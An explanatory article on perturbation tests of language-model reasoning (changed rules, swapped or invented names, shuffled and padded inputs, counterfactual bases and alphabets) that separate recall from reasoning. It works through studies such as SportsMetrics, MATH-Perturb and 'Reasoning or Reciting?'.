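# Testing language model reasoning by altering benchmark problems: changed rules, longer inputs, scrambled order and swapped names

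## What a perturbation test is and what it can tell apart

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with known answers that researchers use to measure and compare AI systems. A language model is a program that learns from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Its usual score on a benchmark is accuracy, the share of problems where its final answer matches the known answer. GSM8K, one of the best-known benchmarks, has about 8,500 grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps of arithmetic. A high score on it looks like evidence that a model can reason through such problems.

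People post benchmark problems, often with solutions, on websites and in code repositories, and developers collect training text from the same places. When benchmark problems or their answers end up in a model's training data, researchers call it contamination. Contamination lets a model succeed by recall, which means producing an answer or a solution method from what it learned in training instead of from the problem as stated. Accuracy on the original benchmark cannot separate recall from reasoning, because a correct answer gets the same score either way.

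A perturbation test tries to separate them by altering the problem. A perturbation is a deliberate, controlled change to a benchmark problem, such as different numbers, a new rule, another order or some extra text. The tester gives the same model both versions of the problem, called a pair, and marks both answers. Barker, Lakha and colleagues (2026), in *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks*, stress that the purpose is diagnosis, not just to make the task harder. If a model gets 90 of 100 originals right and 80 of the altered versions, the gap is 10 percentage points. That gap could come from 14 problems the model got right only in the original version and 4 it got right only in the altered version. Pairs with one right answer and one wrong are called flips, so this example has 18.

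What a test can reveal depends heavily on whether the change alters the correct answer. *Evaluating LLMs' Mathematical and Coding Competency through Ontology-guided Interventions* (Hong, Majumdar and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a sum about two apples and three more apples, retold with wombats. Both versions come to 2 + 3, so the change is answer-preserving. Changing the three to a four would be answer-changing. Testers can generate many such variants from a template, a problem with slots for names and numbers, and have a program compute each new answer. Hong and colleagues mainly distinguish changes to the reasoning a problem requires from changes to how the problem is expressed. This differs from the distinction based on answers, because a new number can change the answer without changing the reasoning.

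### Three kinds of recall

The simplest kind of memorization is recall of the answer itself. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested for this by giving Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model from Alibaba, the first 60% of each of the 500 competition problems in MATH-500 and letting it continue. It restored the rest of the problem word for word in 54.6% of cases, and 53.6% of its continuations contained the right answer. For Llama-3.1-8B, a model of similar size from Meta, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a newer benchmark, Qwen's figures fell to 0% and 2%. This is strong evidence that Qwen had stored the MATH-500 questions. The evidence that it had stored the answers is a little weaker, because a model that has restored a question can then solve it, and in the example the paper prints, a full solution comes before the answer. A model that does rely on answer recall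 will give the old answer when a change to the problem calls for a new one, and will still be right when the answer stays the same.

A model may instead have learned how problems of a certain type usually go. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, compare a model that has seen three problems in the style of GSM8K with one that has seen 10,000. The first may still need to reason to solve a fourth problem, while the second may solve its 10,001st by doing little more than completing a familiar pattern. This looser kind of exposure is hard to filter out. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the published training data of the model Olmo 3 for items that share the logic of a benchmark problem but not its wording. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming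 tasks. The standard filters they tried each removed at most about 6.5% of such duplicates.

By recalling a memorised method, a model can still solve a problem when only the numbers change, but not when the method no longer applies. In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested for this difference with 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, the collection from which MATH-500 comes. They wrote two versions of each problem with as few edits as possible, a simple one that the original method still solves and a hard one that it does not. Both versions have new answers, so a memorised answer is wrong for either.

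One of the original problems is to find the probability that three people chosen at random from ten at a round table are sitting in consecutive seats. There are 120 ways to choose three people, and 10 of them are consecutive, so the probability is 1/12. In the hard version, the three people give presentations in a set order, and the first must sit next to the second and the second next to the third. The second presenter can be in any of 10 seats, with the other two on either side in 2 possible arrangements, so 20 of the 720 ordered choices qualify and the probability is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, answered 1/12. In its chain of thought, the intermediate steps a model writes before its final answer, it treated the new condition as equivalent to the old one and followed the old solution.

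The model did not do this every time. It was right in half of 20 repeated trials, and Huang and colleagues attributed 30% of the mistakes to this confusion. They also read 20 errors by o1-mini, an early reasoning model (one trained to write a long chain of thought before answering), and attributed about 40% of them to memorised methods. These are small samples and human judgements, but the working has to be read to identify memorisation. The hard versions are more difficult, so accuracy would fall somewhat even for a model that had memorised nothing, and an answer of 1/12 without working could just as well be recalled.

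Familiar content can also make a problem easier without supplying an answer or a method. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022) found that people and models both did better on the Wason selection task, a puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule, when the rule concerned a realistic situation than when it was abstract. *MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) found something similar with questions about Wikipedia passages. It replaced the people, places, dates and numbers with invented ones and kept the structure of passage and question. All nine models did worse on reasoning questions whose answers changed as a result. Only 1.0% to 3.2% of each model's wrong answers repeated the original answer (this share is the shortcut rate), so the models had lost some help from familiar content but were seldom repeating memorized answers.

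If familiarity is what helps, accuracy should fall modestly whenever the names become strange, even where the correct answer stays the same, and wrong answers should not cluster on the old answer. The results of Tighidet and colleagues fit the prediction about wrong answers well. They fit the prediction about accuracy less well, since only three of the nine models fell by a statistically significant amount on reasoning questions whose answers did not change.

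### One small game, four changes

A very short basketball game illustrates the differences. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) made the same kinds of change to real professional games in *SportsMetrics*. In this invented game, Ana scores a 3 and a 1 for the Reds, and Bo scores a 2. For the Blues, Cy scores two 2s and Di scores a 1. The Reds win 6–5. Suppose that a model was trained on this game and its final score.

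If the rule changes so that every basket counts 1, the score is 3–3, because each team made three baskets. If the normal rule stays but Bo and Di swap teams, with every basket as before, the Reds have Ana's 4 points and Di's 1, the Blues have Cy's 4 and Bo's 2, and the score is 5–6. Shuffling the six plays does not change the original score, because a sum is the same in any order. Adding missed shots, timeouts or other distractors (material that does not affect the answer) also leaves it unchanged.

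| Version of the game | Correct score | A model that recites the known score | A model that always adds the usual basket values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6–5 | 6–5, right | 6–5, right |
| Every basket counts 1 | 3–3 | 6–5, wrong | 6–5, wrong |
| Bo and Di swap teams | 5–6 | 6–5, wrong | 5–6, right |
| Plays shuffled | 6–5 | 6–5, right | 6–5, right |
| Distractors added | 6–5 | 6–5, right | 6–5, right |

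A model that recites 6–5 fails on the new rule and the swapped teams, but passes on the shuffled and padded versions without reading a single play. A model that reads every play but adds the points in the ordinary way out of habit also answers 6–5 under the new rule, so that wrong answer does not reveal whether the model recalled the score or the method. The team swap in the last column separates the two cases, because only the model that recalled the score fails it. A comprehension check is a separate question that tests whether the model understood the changed rule. If the model can state that Ana's long shot is now worth 1 and still answers 6–5, it did not simply miss the instruction.

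The swap is harder to interpret when the players are real. Suppose Bo and Di were stars whose teams every fan knows. The text would then contradict what the model learned in training, which researchers call a knowledge conflict. A model that credited both players' baskets to their real teams would answer 6–5 even if it had never seen this game.

Shuffling and padding test robustness, by checking whether a model that can do the arithmetic still does it when the problem is long or out of order. A model may fail only because it lost track of the quantities. Passing is not evidence against answer recall, because these changes keep the answer the same and so expose recall only if they stop the model from recognising the problem.

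In *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied how much change that takes by deliberately training ten models on the test questions of five benchmarks. They compared each contaminated model with its original, question by question. On GSM8K, the milder of their two training recipes changed whether a model was right on about 25% of the unaltered problems. The figure was still 25% with synonyms swapped in and 26% with the problems translated into Chinese. But on RepliQA, a set of questions about fictional people and events, translation into Chinese cut the figure from 29% to 3%. Perhaps the models no longer connected the Chinese RepliQA questions with the English ones they had learned, whereas training on arithmetic problems had taught them something about method that still applied after translation, though this is a guess.

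Rewriting questions to change their meaning was more reliable, but it also partly changed what they measured. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the heavier training recipe changed the outcome on 13% of the original questions but only 2% to 6% of the rewritten ones. However, the uncontaminated models' right and wrong answers on the rewritten questions matched their results on the originals only about three-quarters of the time. Testers therefore need control edits (harmless changes or plain reruns) to show how much scores move when nothing relevant has changed.

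### Early history

The method is older than today's language models. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) used SQuAD, a test in which a system answers questions about a Wikipedia paragraph. They added a sentence to the end of each paragraph that resembled the question but did not answer it. One question asked which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII. A system that had correctly answered John Elway switched to Jeff Dean when the added sentence mentioned Dean's jersey number in "Champ Bowl XXXIV". Across sixteen systems, the average F1 score, which measures overlap with the correct answer, fell from 75% to 36%. This score used the most damaging of several added sentences for each question and system. Human scores, based on the same kind of selection, fell from 93% to 80%. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast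 Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) instead asked experts to make small edits that usually do change the correct answer. They called adversarial examples "almost the methodological opposite" of this approach. Model performance dropped on all ten datasets, by as much as 26 points, while people did nearly as well as before on most of the four datasets where the team checked. They also warned that such tests can only reveal failure, since nobody can write every possible variation of a problem.

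Patel, Bhattamishra and Goyal (2021), in *Are NLP Models really able to Solve Simple Math Word Problems?*, applied both sorts of edit to arithmetic problems. They found that a system could solve 78% of the problems in one benchmark with the question deleted, because the likely sum could be guessed from the story alone. So they turned 100 seed problems into a set of 1,000 variations called SVAMP. In one of them, Jack has 8 pens, Mary has 5, and Jack gives Mary 3. Asking about Mary's pens instead of Jack's changes the answer from 5 to 8, while mentioning the gift first leaves it at 5. The best system scored 43.8% on SVAMP, but the systems tested were small and built for word problems. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) tested a far larger language model, specialised in mathematics and science, by changing the wording or numbers in twenty MATH problems it had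 solved. The results were more reassuring, with little sign of memorisation, though twenty problems is a small sample. *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) returned to deleting the question and found that some recent models still reach the expected answer, by the same steps they write for the full problem. Near-copies in the training data would explain this, but so, in part, would stories like Jack's, where most readers could guess the missing question.

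## One experiment with all four changes: basketball games retold to language models

The altered problems in these early tests were at most a paragraph long. SportsMetrics, the benchmark on which the Ana and Bo game is based, used written accounts of whole professional games and added a test with unfamiliar names. The models it tested date from 2023 and have long been surpassed, but anyone running such a test today has the same problems interpreting the results.

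### Adding up a basketball game

Hu and colleagues collected the sports network ESPN's play-by-play accounts of 28,492 NBA basketball games and 5,867 NFL American football games from 2002 to 2023. They randomly picked 100 games from each sport as test problems. An average basketball account has 466 plays and 6,229 tokens, the word fragments that models process. Each play is a line with a time and an event, such as "Jalen Duren offensive rebound" or "Zach LaVine makes 27-foot three point jumper (Ayo Dosunmu assists)". Hu and colleagues withheld the running score that ESPN shows beside the plays.

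A separate table listed the players on each team. To find a team's total, a model had to spot every successful shot, work out its value (1 for a free throw, 2 or 3 for any other basket), look up the scorer's team and add the points. It had to enter the totals in JSON, a text format with labelled fields, and every field started as "null" (empty). Hu and colleagues required a JSON answer, according to the notes released with their code. This probably left little room for a chain of thought, so the models may have had to do most of the addition without writing down the steps.

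Four of the seven models received a whole game at once: GPT-4-1106-preview and GPT-3.5-Turbo-1106 from OpenAI, Claude 2.1 from Anthropic and Gemini Pro from Google DeepMind. The other three, an older GPT-3.5-Turbo (0613), Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-2-13B-Chat, could handle only shorter texts, so they received each game one quarter at a time and the testers added up the four results.

For the new rule, Hu and colleagues told the models that every scoring play counts 1 point. For the swap, they chose two players at random from each team and exchanged them in the team table. Neither change altered the plays.

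To shuffle a game, the researchers gave each non-scoring play a 20% chance of appearing twice, then put all the plays in random order while keeping the timestamps in sequence. About three-quarters of plays score nothing, so the duplicates made a game about 15% longer. If a model does worse on this version, either the order or the extra text could be responsible. In further runs, they removed or duplicated non-scoring plays at rates of up to 50%. Models generally did better with fewer such plays and worse with more, although the performance of GPT-3.5-Turbo-1106 and Gemini Pro hardly changed.

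To study length, the team compared longer test games with shorter ones instead of altering any. GPT-4 did well on the shorter games and worse on the longer ones. This is weaker evidence than comparing short and long versions of the same game, because a longer game may have more baskets for the model to overlook. The range of lengths was also narrow, since the longest account was less than a fifth longer than the average.

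The results below are average absolute errors. If a team scored 102 points, answers of 92 and 112 both count as errors of 10.

| Model | Normal rule | Every basket counts 1 | Two players per team swapped | Plays duplicated and shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo-1106 | 9.45 | 14.10 | 13.53 | 9.89 |
| Gemini Pro | 17.62 | 25.99 | 17.78 | 14.85 |
| Claude 2.1 | 21.73 | 22.28 | 17.12 | 31.11 |
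| GPT-4-1106-preview | 25.17 | 14.55 | 39.91 | 49.57 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo-0613 | 94.34 | 18.22 | 88.25 | 89.11 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 73.53 | 26.79 | 70.69 | 103.24 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 70.77 | 83.04 | 53.98 | 81.09 |

ESPN publishes the final score of each of these games, and a model that recited those scores would have zero error under the normal rule. No model came close to zero in the first column of results, so the models must rarely have recalled exact final scores.

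It is harder to rule out that the models relied on general knowledge of typical scores. Hu and colleagues put a typical team total at 100 to 120 points. Answering 110 every time would be at most 10 points off for any team in that range, and the best model was off by 9.45 on average. Always guessing 110 would do somewhat worse in practice because many real totals fall outside the range. Still, an average error of this size is not good evidence that a model used the plays.

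### Setting the new-rule errors beside the true totals

GPT-4's error fell from 25.17 to 14.55 when every basket counted as 1 point. Hu and colleagues considered this rule relatively easy because a model only has to count baskets. But the rule also lowers the true totals, and smaller totals tend to produce smaller errors.

The paper's example is a game between the Chicago Bulls and the Detroit Pistons, which Detroit won 118–102. theScore's *Chicago Bulls @ Detroit Pistons on October 28, 2023* (2023) lists 39 field goals (baskets other than free throws) and 13 free throws for Chicago, and 45 and 16 for Detroit. Under the new rule, the correct totals are the sums of these shots, 52 for Chicago and 61 for Detroit. A model that added correctly but ignored the rule would answer 102 and 118, which are 50 and 57 points too high.

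Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) report in *When Reasoning Meets Information Aggregation*, a follow-up by the same team, that real quarters from the same collection had 29 scoring plays on average, or 58 baskets per team in a full game. Figures from the collection's early years are similar. The Dallas Mavericks averaged 38.5 field goals and 18.1 free throws in 2002–03, according to the sports statistics site StatMuse, or about 57 baskets, counting free throws, for 103 points. The league average later rose to 114.7 points in 2022–23, according to the Associated Press' *Inside the NBA numbers* (2023). A round 105 points per team is close enough for a comparison.

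| Who answers | Error under the normal rule | Error when every basket counts 1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo-1106 | 9.45 (9% of the true total) | 14.10 (24%) |
| GPT-4-1106-preview | 25.17 (24%) | 14.55 (25%) |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 70.77 (67%) | 83.04 (143%) |
| A perfect adder that ignores the new rule | 0 | about 47 |
| A model that always answers 0 | about 105 | about 58 |

GPT-4's error did not fall as a share of the true total. The other three models that received whole games did worse by this measure, and GPT-3.5-Turbo-1106 did much worse. So the new rule was not easier for any of the four, and GPT-4's apparent improvement comes from the smaller totals.

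Six of the seven models, however, had errors well below the 47-point error that a perfect adder would make by ignoring the rule. This suggests that most of the models did not simply ignore it, but two mistakes can cancel out. A model that still counted 2s and 3s but overlooked 45% of the points would also end up near the correct total of 58. Ruling this out would require the individual answers, or at least a record of whether they were too high or too low.

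Llama-2 did worse than a model that ignored the changed rule, and even worse than one that always answered zero. An answer can be off by more than the true total only if it is more than double that total, so at least some of Llama-2's answers must have been that high. Applying the usual scoring cannot explain this, because it gives a little less than double. Llama-2 was also off by 71 points under the normal rule. Since it could not do the original task, its failure on the altered one is almost no evidence about recall.

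The older GPT-3.5-Turbo had the strangest results. Its error was about 90 points on each of the three versions with normal scoring but only 18 under the new rule, where it nearly matched the newer GPT-3.5-Turbo. If it could find and count the baskets in one version, it presumably could in the others. It may have mishandled the addition of 2s and 3s, or had trouble with the format or the quarter-by-quarter procedure, but the averages don't show which.

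### Why ignoring a swap can cost nothing

Ignoring the new rule always makes a model's team totals wrong, because every team makes some baskets worth more than 1 point. Swapping players changes the totals only if the departing players scored a different number of points from the arriving ones. If they scored the same, a model that ignores the altered table still gets both totals right.

The Chicago–Detroit game is again an example. FOX 32 Chicago's *Zach LaVine’s 51 points not enough for Bulls in 118-102 loss* (2023) gives the leading players' points, and Sports Forecaster (2023) lists two Chicago starters, Patrick Williams and Coby White, with zero points.

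| Chicago players leaving | Detroit players leaving | New score, Chicago–Detroit | Error per team if a model ignores the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeRozan (20), Vucevic (12) | Duren (23), Thompson (9) | 102–118 | 0 |
| Williams (0), White (0) | Burks (18), Thompson (9) | 129–91 | 27 |
| LaVine (51), DeRozan (20) | Burks (18), Thompson (9) | 58–162 | 44 |

Hu and colleagues chose players at random, so their 100 games probably include many swaps between players who scored little, and ignoring those swaps would add little error. Gemini Pro's error barely changed, from 17.62 to 17.78. The model may have followed the new table, or it may have ignored swaps of this kind. To tell which, a reader would need to know how much error ignoring the swap would add in each test game, or see scores for only the games where the swap moved many points.

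Claude 2.1's error fell from 21.73 to 17.12, and Llama-2's fell by almost 17 points. A swap doesn't make the addition easier, so these improvements are probably noise. Other differences in the table, such as GPT-3.5-Turbo-1106's 4-point rise in error, could also be noise.

GPT-4's error rose by almost 15 points, which is harder to dismiss. It may have kept crediting players to their real teams, a case of knowledge conflict. But the plays also point to the real teams. In one play from the illustrated game, Alec Burks hits a three-pointer and Jalen Duren gets the assist. If the altered table moves Duren to Chicago, he appears to help the other team score. A model could reasonably infer from that line alone that the two are teammates.

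### Blank answers and ambiguous names

Hu and colleagues found zeros or nulls in 79% of the JSON objects GPT-4 returned, and attributed part of its poor performance to these values. The template began with nulls, so a null may mean only that the model never filled in the field. In that case the model failed to produce the requested output, but this is weak evidence that it couldn't have worked out the total.

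The 79% cannot all be blank team totals. If GPT-4 had answered zero that often, its average error under the normal rule would have been over 80 points, but it was 25. Most of these objects must have had a usable total or belonged to a harder version of the task, in which the models also tracked shots, rebounds, assists, steals, blocks and fouls. Even a small share of blanks would distort the comparison, though, because each one adds about 105 points of error, and 14 more per hundred totals would account for the whole rise after the swap.

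The football results support the suspicion that GPT-4's basketball scores understate its ability. Hu and colleagues judged the order of plays too important in football for the rule change, swap or shuffle, so they tested only how well models tracked passing statistics. GPT-4 had the smallest errors on every statistic. It was off by 35 passing yards and GPT-3.5-Turbo-1106 by 65, when a team typically gains 200 to 250. Hu and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 struggled with basketball because scoring is so frequent. This is plausible, but unfilled fields would also raise its errors, and the published averages do not separate the two causes.

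The test with changed names is the hardest to interpret. Hu and colleagues replaced some players' names with those of science fiction characters, and every model did significantly worse. They suggest that models may use familiar basketball names to guess team scores instead of analysing the plays. If so, this result would be the clearest sign of recall in the experiment.

However, they also write that this change did not alter the text of the plays. If the new names appeared only in the team table, a play would still credit the real player, whom the table no longer listed. A model could then assign the points only by remembering the player's real team. Even a model that read every line perfectly would lose accuracy, and a model that remembered team rosters well would have an advantage.

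The paper is also inconsistent about the sport. Its description of the method places the renaming in NFL games, but its explanation of the result refers to basketball players. In the description published with the data, Hu and colleagues label the renaming test as NFL only. They write that they replaced players from both teams with names from films, but don't specify whether they also changed the plays, so this result cannot support the conclusion that the models were guessing from names.

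### Shorter pieces and invented games

Models still did badly on full games in early 2024, so Hu and colleagues switched to single quarters in their follow-up study. They tested six newer models on 400 quarters of real games and counted an answer as correct only if it matched a team's points exactly. They asked the models to explain their reasoning step by step before giving the result in JSON. Claude 3 Opus got 67% of the totals right, GPT-4o 46% and Llama-3-70B 17%. Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-3.5-Turbo and Llama-3-8B each got less than 5%.

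The researchers then cut each quarter into batches of plays, asked for the points in each batch separately and added up the answers themselves. With batches of ten plays, GPT-4o's accuracy rose to 89%, Claude's to 84% and Llama-3-70B's to 80%. The players, the rules and the wording of the plays stayed the same. So these models could recognise baskets and assign them to teams, and most of their errors on whole quarters came from the number of plays they had to track.

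In one short example from the paper, Charlotte scored 12 points, but Llama-3-8B answered 11. It left out one free throw by Gordon Hayward when listing the scoring plays, then added up its list correctly. A quarter has about 114 plays, so even rare omissions like this are enough to make most exact answers wrong.

Smaller batches were not always better. When given one play at a time, GPT-4o fell back to 73% and Llama-3-70B to 22%. Hu and colleagues explain that the long instructions overshadowed the single line of play, and that some models, Llama-3-8B in particular, invented points. They also asked for each player's points and assigned the players to teams themselves, which spared the model the step that the swap had made harder. GPT-4o improved from 46% to 68%, but Claude slipped from 67% to 61%, so looking up teams did not hold back every model.

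The same study introduced SportsGen, a program that writes accounts of fictional games. It first determines whether a team scores on a possession, with a probability based on the team's efficiency. It then picks a plausible sequence of events, such as a rebound followed by a missed shot, using frequencies from real games. Finally, it describes each event with a template and fills in the players' names. The program records the score as it goes, so the correct answer is known, and no model can have been trained on it because the games are fictional.

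Claude's accuracy on whole quarters from these invented games was 55% and GPT-4o's was 38%, compared with 67% and 46% on real ones. Hu and colleagues suggest this may be because the models know real NBA accounts from training, or because the invented accounts use more varied language, since GPT-4o helped reword the templates.

The results for batches of ten plays make the wording look more important. GPT-4o dropped from 89% on real games to 28% on invented ones, and Claude from 84% to 32%. These losses were several times greater than those for whole quarters. If remembered scores had been helping on the real games, the loss should have been greatest for whole quarters, because a model has little chance of identifying a game from ten plays. Some of the templates are also unclear, such as one for a successful shot that reads "executes a tip shot" without indicating whether the ball went in.

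SportsGen also allowed a cleaner test of names than the science fiction characters had. Hu and colleagues compared invented games that used real NBA teams with three altered versions. In the first, real players were on the wrong teams. In the second, the players had names from FIFA, soccer's governing body, and in the third they were called Player 1, Player 2 and so on. The researchers measured discounted cumulative accuracy, which gives partial credit for near misses. GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B did somewhat worse on the altered versions, while Claude 3 Opus held up better. Gemini and Llama-3-8B scored too low on all versions to support a conclusion.

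These games have no real result, so the declines cannot come from losing a remembered score. For players on the wrong teams, the models' knowledge of their real teams may have interfered. That would not explain the decline with Player 1 and Player 2, who have no real teams. Numbered labels may be easier to mix up, particularly in a text already full of numbers, or familiar names may help a model keep track of who did what.

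### Full box scores with newer models

Upadhyay, Ahuja and colleagues (2026), in *Moneyball with LLMs*, returned to whole basketball games with a benchmark called SporTabSet, using 998 games from the 2021–2022 seasons and 990 from 2025. A model had to produce the complete box score, a table of ten statistics for each of about 24 players, rather than two team totals. Models were scored on the share of cells with exactly the right number. The four models, from 2024 and 2025, were much stronger than those in SportsMetrics, although newer ones have since replaced them too.

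With a single prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash filled 61% of the cells correctly, GPT-4.1 filled 45%, and Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.3-70B each filled about 30%. As with SportsGen, dividing the work helped a lot. When Upadhyay and colleagues asked about one player at a time, GPT-4.1 rose to 67% and Llama to 62%. The models still received the full account of the game, so the difficulty lay mainly in following two dozen players at once. These figures are somewhat inflated because the team reran failed attempts until they produced a valid table.

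They also changed the names, in one version to invented but human-sounding ones and in another to labels such as "player1". In a separate, direct test of memory, they gave the model a game's title and a box score that was empty except for the players' names, with no account of the game.

| Share of cells correct | Real names | Invented names | Numbered players | No account, older games | No account, 2025 games |
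|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61% | 64% | 47% | 37% | 42% |
| GPT-4.1 | 45% | 40% | 38% | 38% | 34% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 30% | 23% | 27% | 28% | 23% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 29% | 27% | 23% | 32% | 28% |

Gemini did slightly better with invented names and much worse with numbers, which suggests that it had trouble telling the labels apart. If it had relied on knowing the players, invented names should have hurt it about as much as numbers did. GPT-4.1 lost a few points either way, while Qwen lost more with invented names than with numbers. The Gemini result needs some caution, because the accuracy drops given in the paper's text, 21 points for invented names and 27 for numbers, do not match its table.

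Llama filled in about as many cells correctly with no account of the game as with the full account, and Qwen nearly as many. The comparison is not exact, because the empty table already had the right rows and columns. But players finish most games with zero, one or two blocks and steals, so a model can get many cells right by guessing small numbers. A model may therefore reach 30% accuracy on this task with very little reading.

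The older games would have been much more likely to appear in training data than those from 2025. Even so, GPT-4.1, Qwen and Llama did only 3 to 5 points worse on the newer games, and Gemini did 5 points better. Exact recall of basketball box scores therefore seems to have helped the models little, if at all.

The results were different for cricket, where Upadhyay and colleagues gave the models only the batsmen's names, the tournament, the venue and the date, and asked for the batting scorecard. GPT-4.1 filled in 58% of the cells correctly for older matches but only 17% for matches from 2025, and Gemini's accuracy fell from 42% to 17%. Both models had evidently learned something about the older matches, or about how those batsmen usually scored.

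The cricket commentaries also allowed a more ordinary shortcut, because they often stated a batsman's final score when he was out. A model could copy that number instead of adding up the runs. GPT-4.1 got 89% of the batting cells right with these summaries in place and 61% when the researchers masked them.

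## Experiments that change the rules

The one-point basketball rule was hard to interpret partly because the models could barely add up the score of an ordinary game. A changed rule reveals more when the model already does the original task well. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) built eleven tests on that principle in *Reasoning or Reciting?*. The models they tested are long out of date, but later studies reused parts of the design.

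### Eleven familiar tasks with one assumption changed

Wu and colleagues describe a task as a function of an input and a "world", meaning the conditions people normally take for granted. In the sum 25 + 16, the input is the two numbers and the world includes the number base. In base 10 the answer is 41. In base 9 the column-by-column procedure is the same, but you carry at nine instead of ten, so 5 + 6 makes one nine with two left over, and the answer is 42.

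Most training text assumes the usual rules, such as arithmetic in base 10. A model that has learned a general procedure for addition should do about as well in base 9, so a drop in performance suggests that a model's procedure only works in base 10. This inference depends on the two versions being about equally hard.

Wu and colleagues also included a comprehension check for each task. For base 9, they asked which number comes after a given one. The number after 18, for example, is 20.

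The table gives GPT-4's accuracy when it was prompted to think step by step, except for program writing, where the prompt didn't include that instruction. The program-writing results cover only the problems where the change matters. Ranges cover several versions of the same change.

| Task | What changed | Usual version | Changed version | Comprehension check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | Base 9 instead of base 10 | 98.2% | 38.6% | 90.0% |
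| Working out a program's output | Lists numbered from 1 instead of 0 | 73.5% | 24.8% | 90.9% |
| Writing a program | Lists numbered from 1 instead of 0 | 82.5% | 40.5% | 78.1% |
| Finding a sentence's subject and verb | Five other word orders | 76.0% | 66–70% | 95–100% |
| Judging whether a conclusion follows | Premises that defy common sense | 98.8% | 82.7% | 97.4% |
| Giving objects' coordinates | Compass directions swapped, rotated or scrambled | 98.0% | 9–71% | 100% |
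| Drawing an object with code | Object upside down or turned | 86.0% | 47–52% | 87–99% |
| Fingering guitar chords | Strings retuned | 42.5% | 10–26% | 100% |
| Naming a note in a famous melody | A different key | 64.3% | 44.9% | 94.3% |
| Judging whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops start in each other's places | 87.8% | 53.6% | 100% |
| Completing a set in the card game SET | Rule for one attribute inverted | 100% | 61.0% | 96.0% |

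GPT-4 did worse on every task when the rules were changed, although it usually passed the check of whether it understood the change. In chess, it always gave the new positions of the knights and bishops correctly. But when it judged whether openings were legal, it did barely better than guessing, which would be right half the time because half the openings were legal. When the compass was turned by 180 degrees, it stated every new direction correctly but placed all three objects correctly in only 9% of cases.

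The arithmetic results allow a closer look, because Wu and colleagues tried several bases and prompts.

| GPT-4, two-digit addition | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering straight away | 82.3% | 23.4% | 100% | 38.4% | 63.0% |
| Thinking step by step | 60.2% | 38.6% | 98.2% | 56.5% | 74.0% |
| Step by step, after 16 worked examples | 99.9% | 88.4% | 99.9% | 86.9% | 88.7% |

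About a quarter of two-digit sums that can be written in base 9 need no carrying, so they have the same answer in base 10. If the test had included many of these, a model that added in base 10 anyway would have scored well above zero. Anthropic's Claude 1.3 got 99.8% in base 10 and 0.2% in base 9 when it answered straight away, so almost all the test problems must have been sums whose answers differ between the two bases.

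Wu and colleagues concede that base 9 may be slightly harder than base 10, because its sums have more digits on average. GPT-4's results in base 8 suggest that this explains only a small part of the difference. Base 8 should be at least as hard by the same reasoning, yet GPT-4 did far better in it than in base 9, with or without step-by-step working. Base 8, unlike base 9, is common in computing, so exposure in training fits the pattern better than difficulty does.

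Exposure could have given the model either stored answers or a practised method. Only 8,100 pairs of two-digit numbers exist, so a model could plausibly have stored all the sums. There are 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers, yet GPT-4 still added such pairs correctly 83% of the time in base 10, compared with 15% in base 9. Wu and colleagues see the slow decline in base 10 as a sign of memorised answers, but a method that works reliably only in base 10 seems to explain the four-digit results better.

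The worked examples make the model look more adaptable. With 16 examples, the gap between base 10 and base 9 shrank from about 60 points to under 12, though Wu and colleagues stress that a gap remained and that further gains were levelling off. A model that could only recite base-10 arithmetic would be unlikely to have learned so much from so few examples.

The researchers conclude that reasoning and reciting "can co-exist in a continuum". Models mostly scored above chance on the changed tasks, and those that did better on the usual versions also tended to do better on the changed ones. Wu and colleagues also warn that some changed problems can be converted back to the familiar version. If the premises of a logic problem about dogs now concern headphones, a model could replace the headphones with dogs and recall the original solution. A good score on a changed task can therefore also overstate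 how well a model reasons.

### Altered alphabets and the counting dispute

Wu and colleagues suspected that people could adapt to such changes if they had enough time, but they did not test anyone. A dispute about letter puzzles led to tests on people. In these puzzles, "a b c d" becomes "a b c e", and the solver has to change "i j k l" in the same way. Most people answer "i j k m". The psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported in 2023 that GPT-3 beat the average score of a group of undergraduates on most types of these puzzles.

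In *Response*, Hodel and West (2023) suspected that GPT-3 was repeating familiar material, so they rearranged the alphabet and, in some puzzles, had letters move by two places instead of one. GPT-3 then did much worse than people on nearly every type of puzzle. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) made the test more systematic. They moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters, or replaced the letters with symbols, and printed the new alphabet above each puzzle. In one of their alphabets, "b" and "u" trade places, so "b" comes after "t" and "q r s t" should become "q r s b". A model that followed the ordinary alphabet would answer "q r s u".

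Researchers recruited 263 people online and gave each of them 14 puzzles. Averaged over all alphabets, people got 75.4% of the simplest type right, compared with 48.8% for GPT-3, 45.2% for GPT-4 and 35.0% for GPT-3.5. People did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models did worse with the altered ones and worst with symbols.

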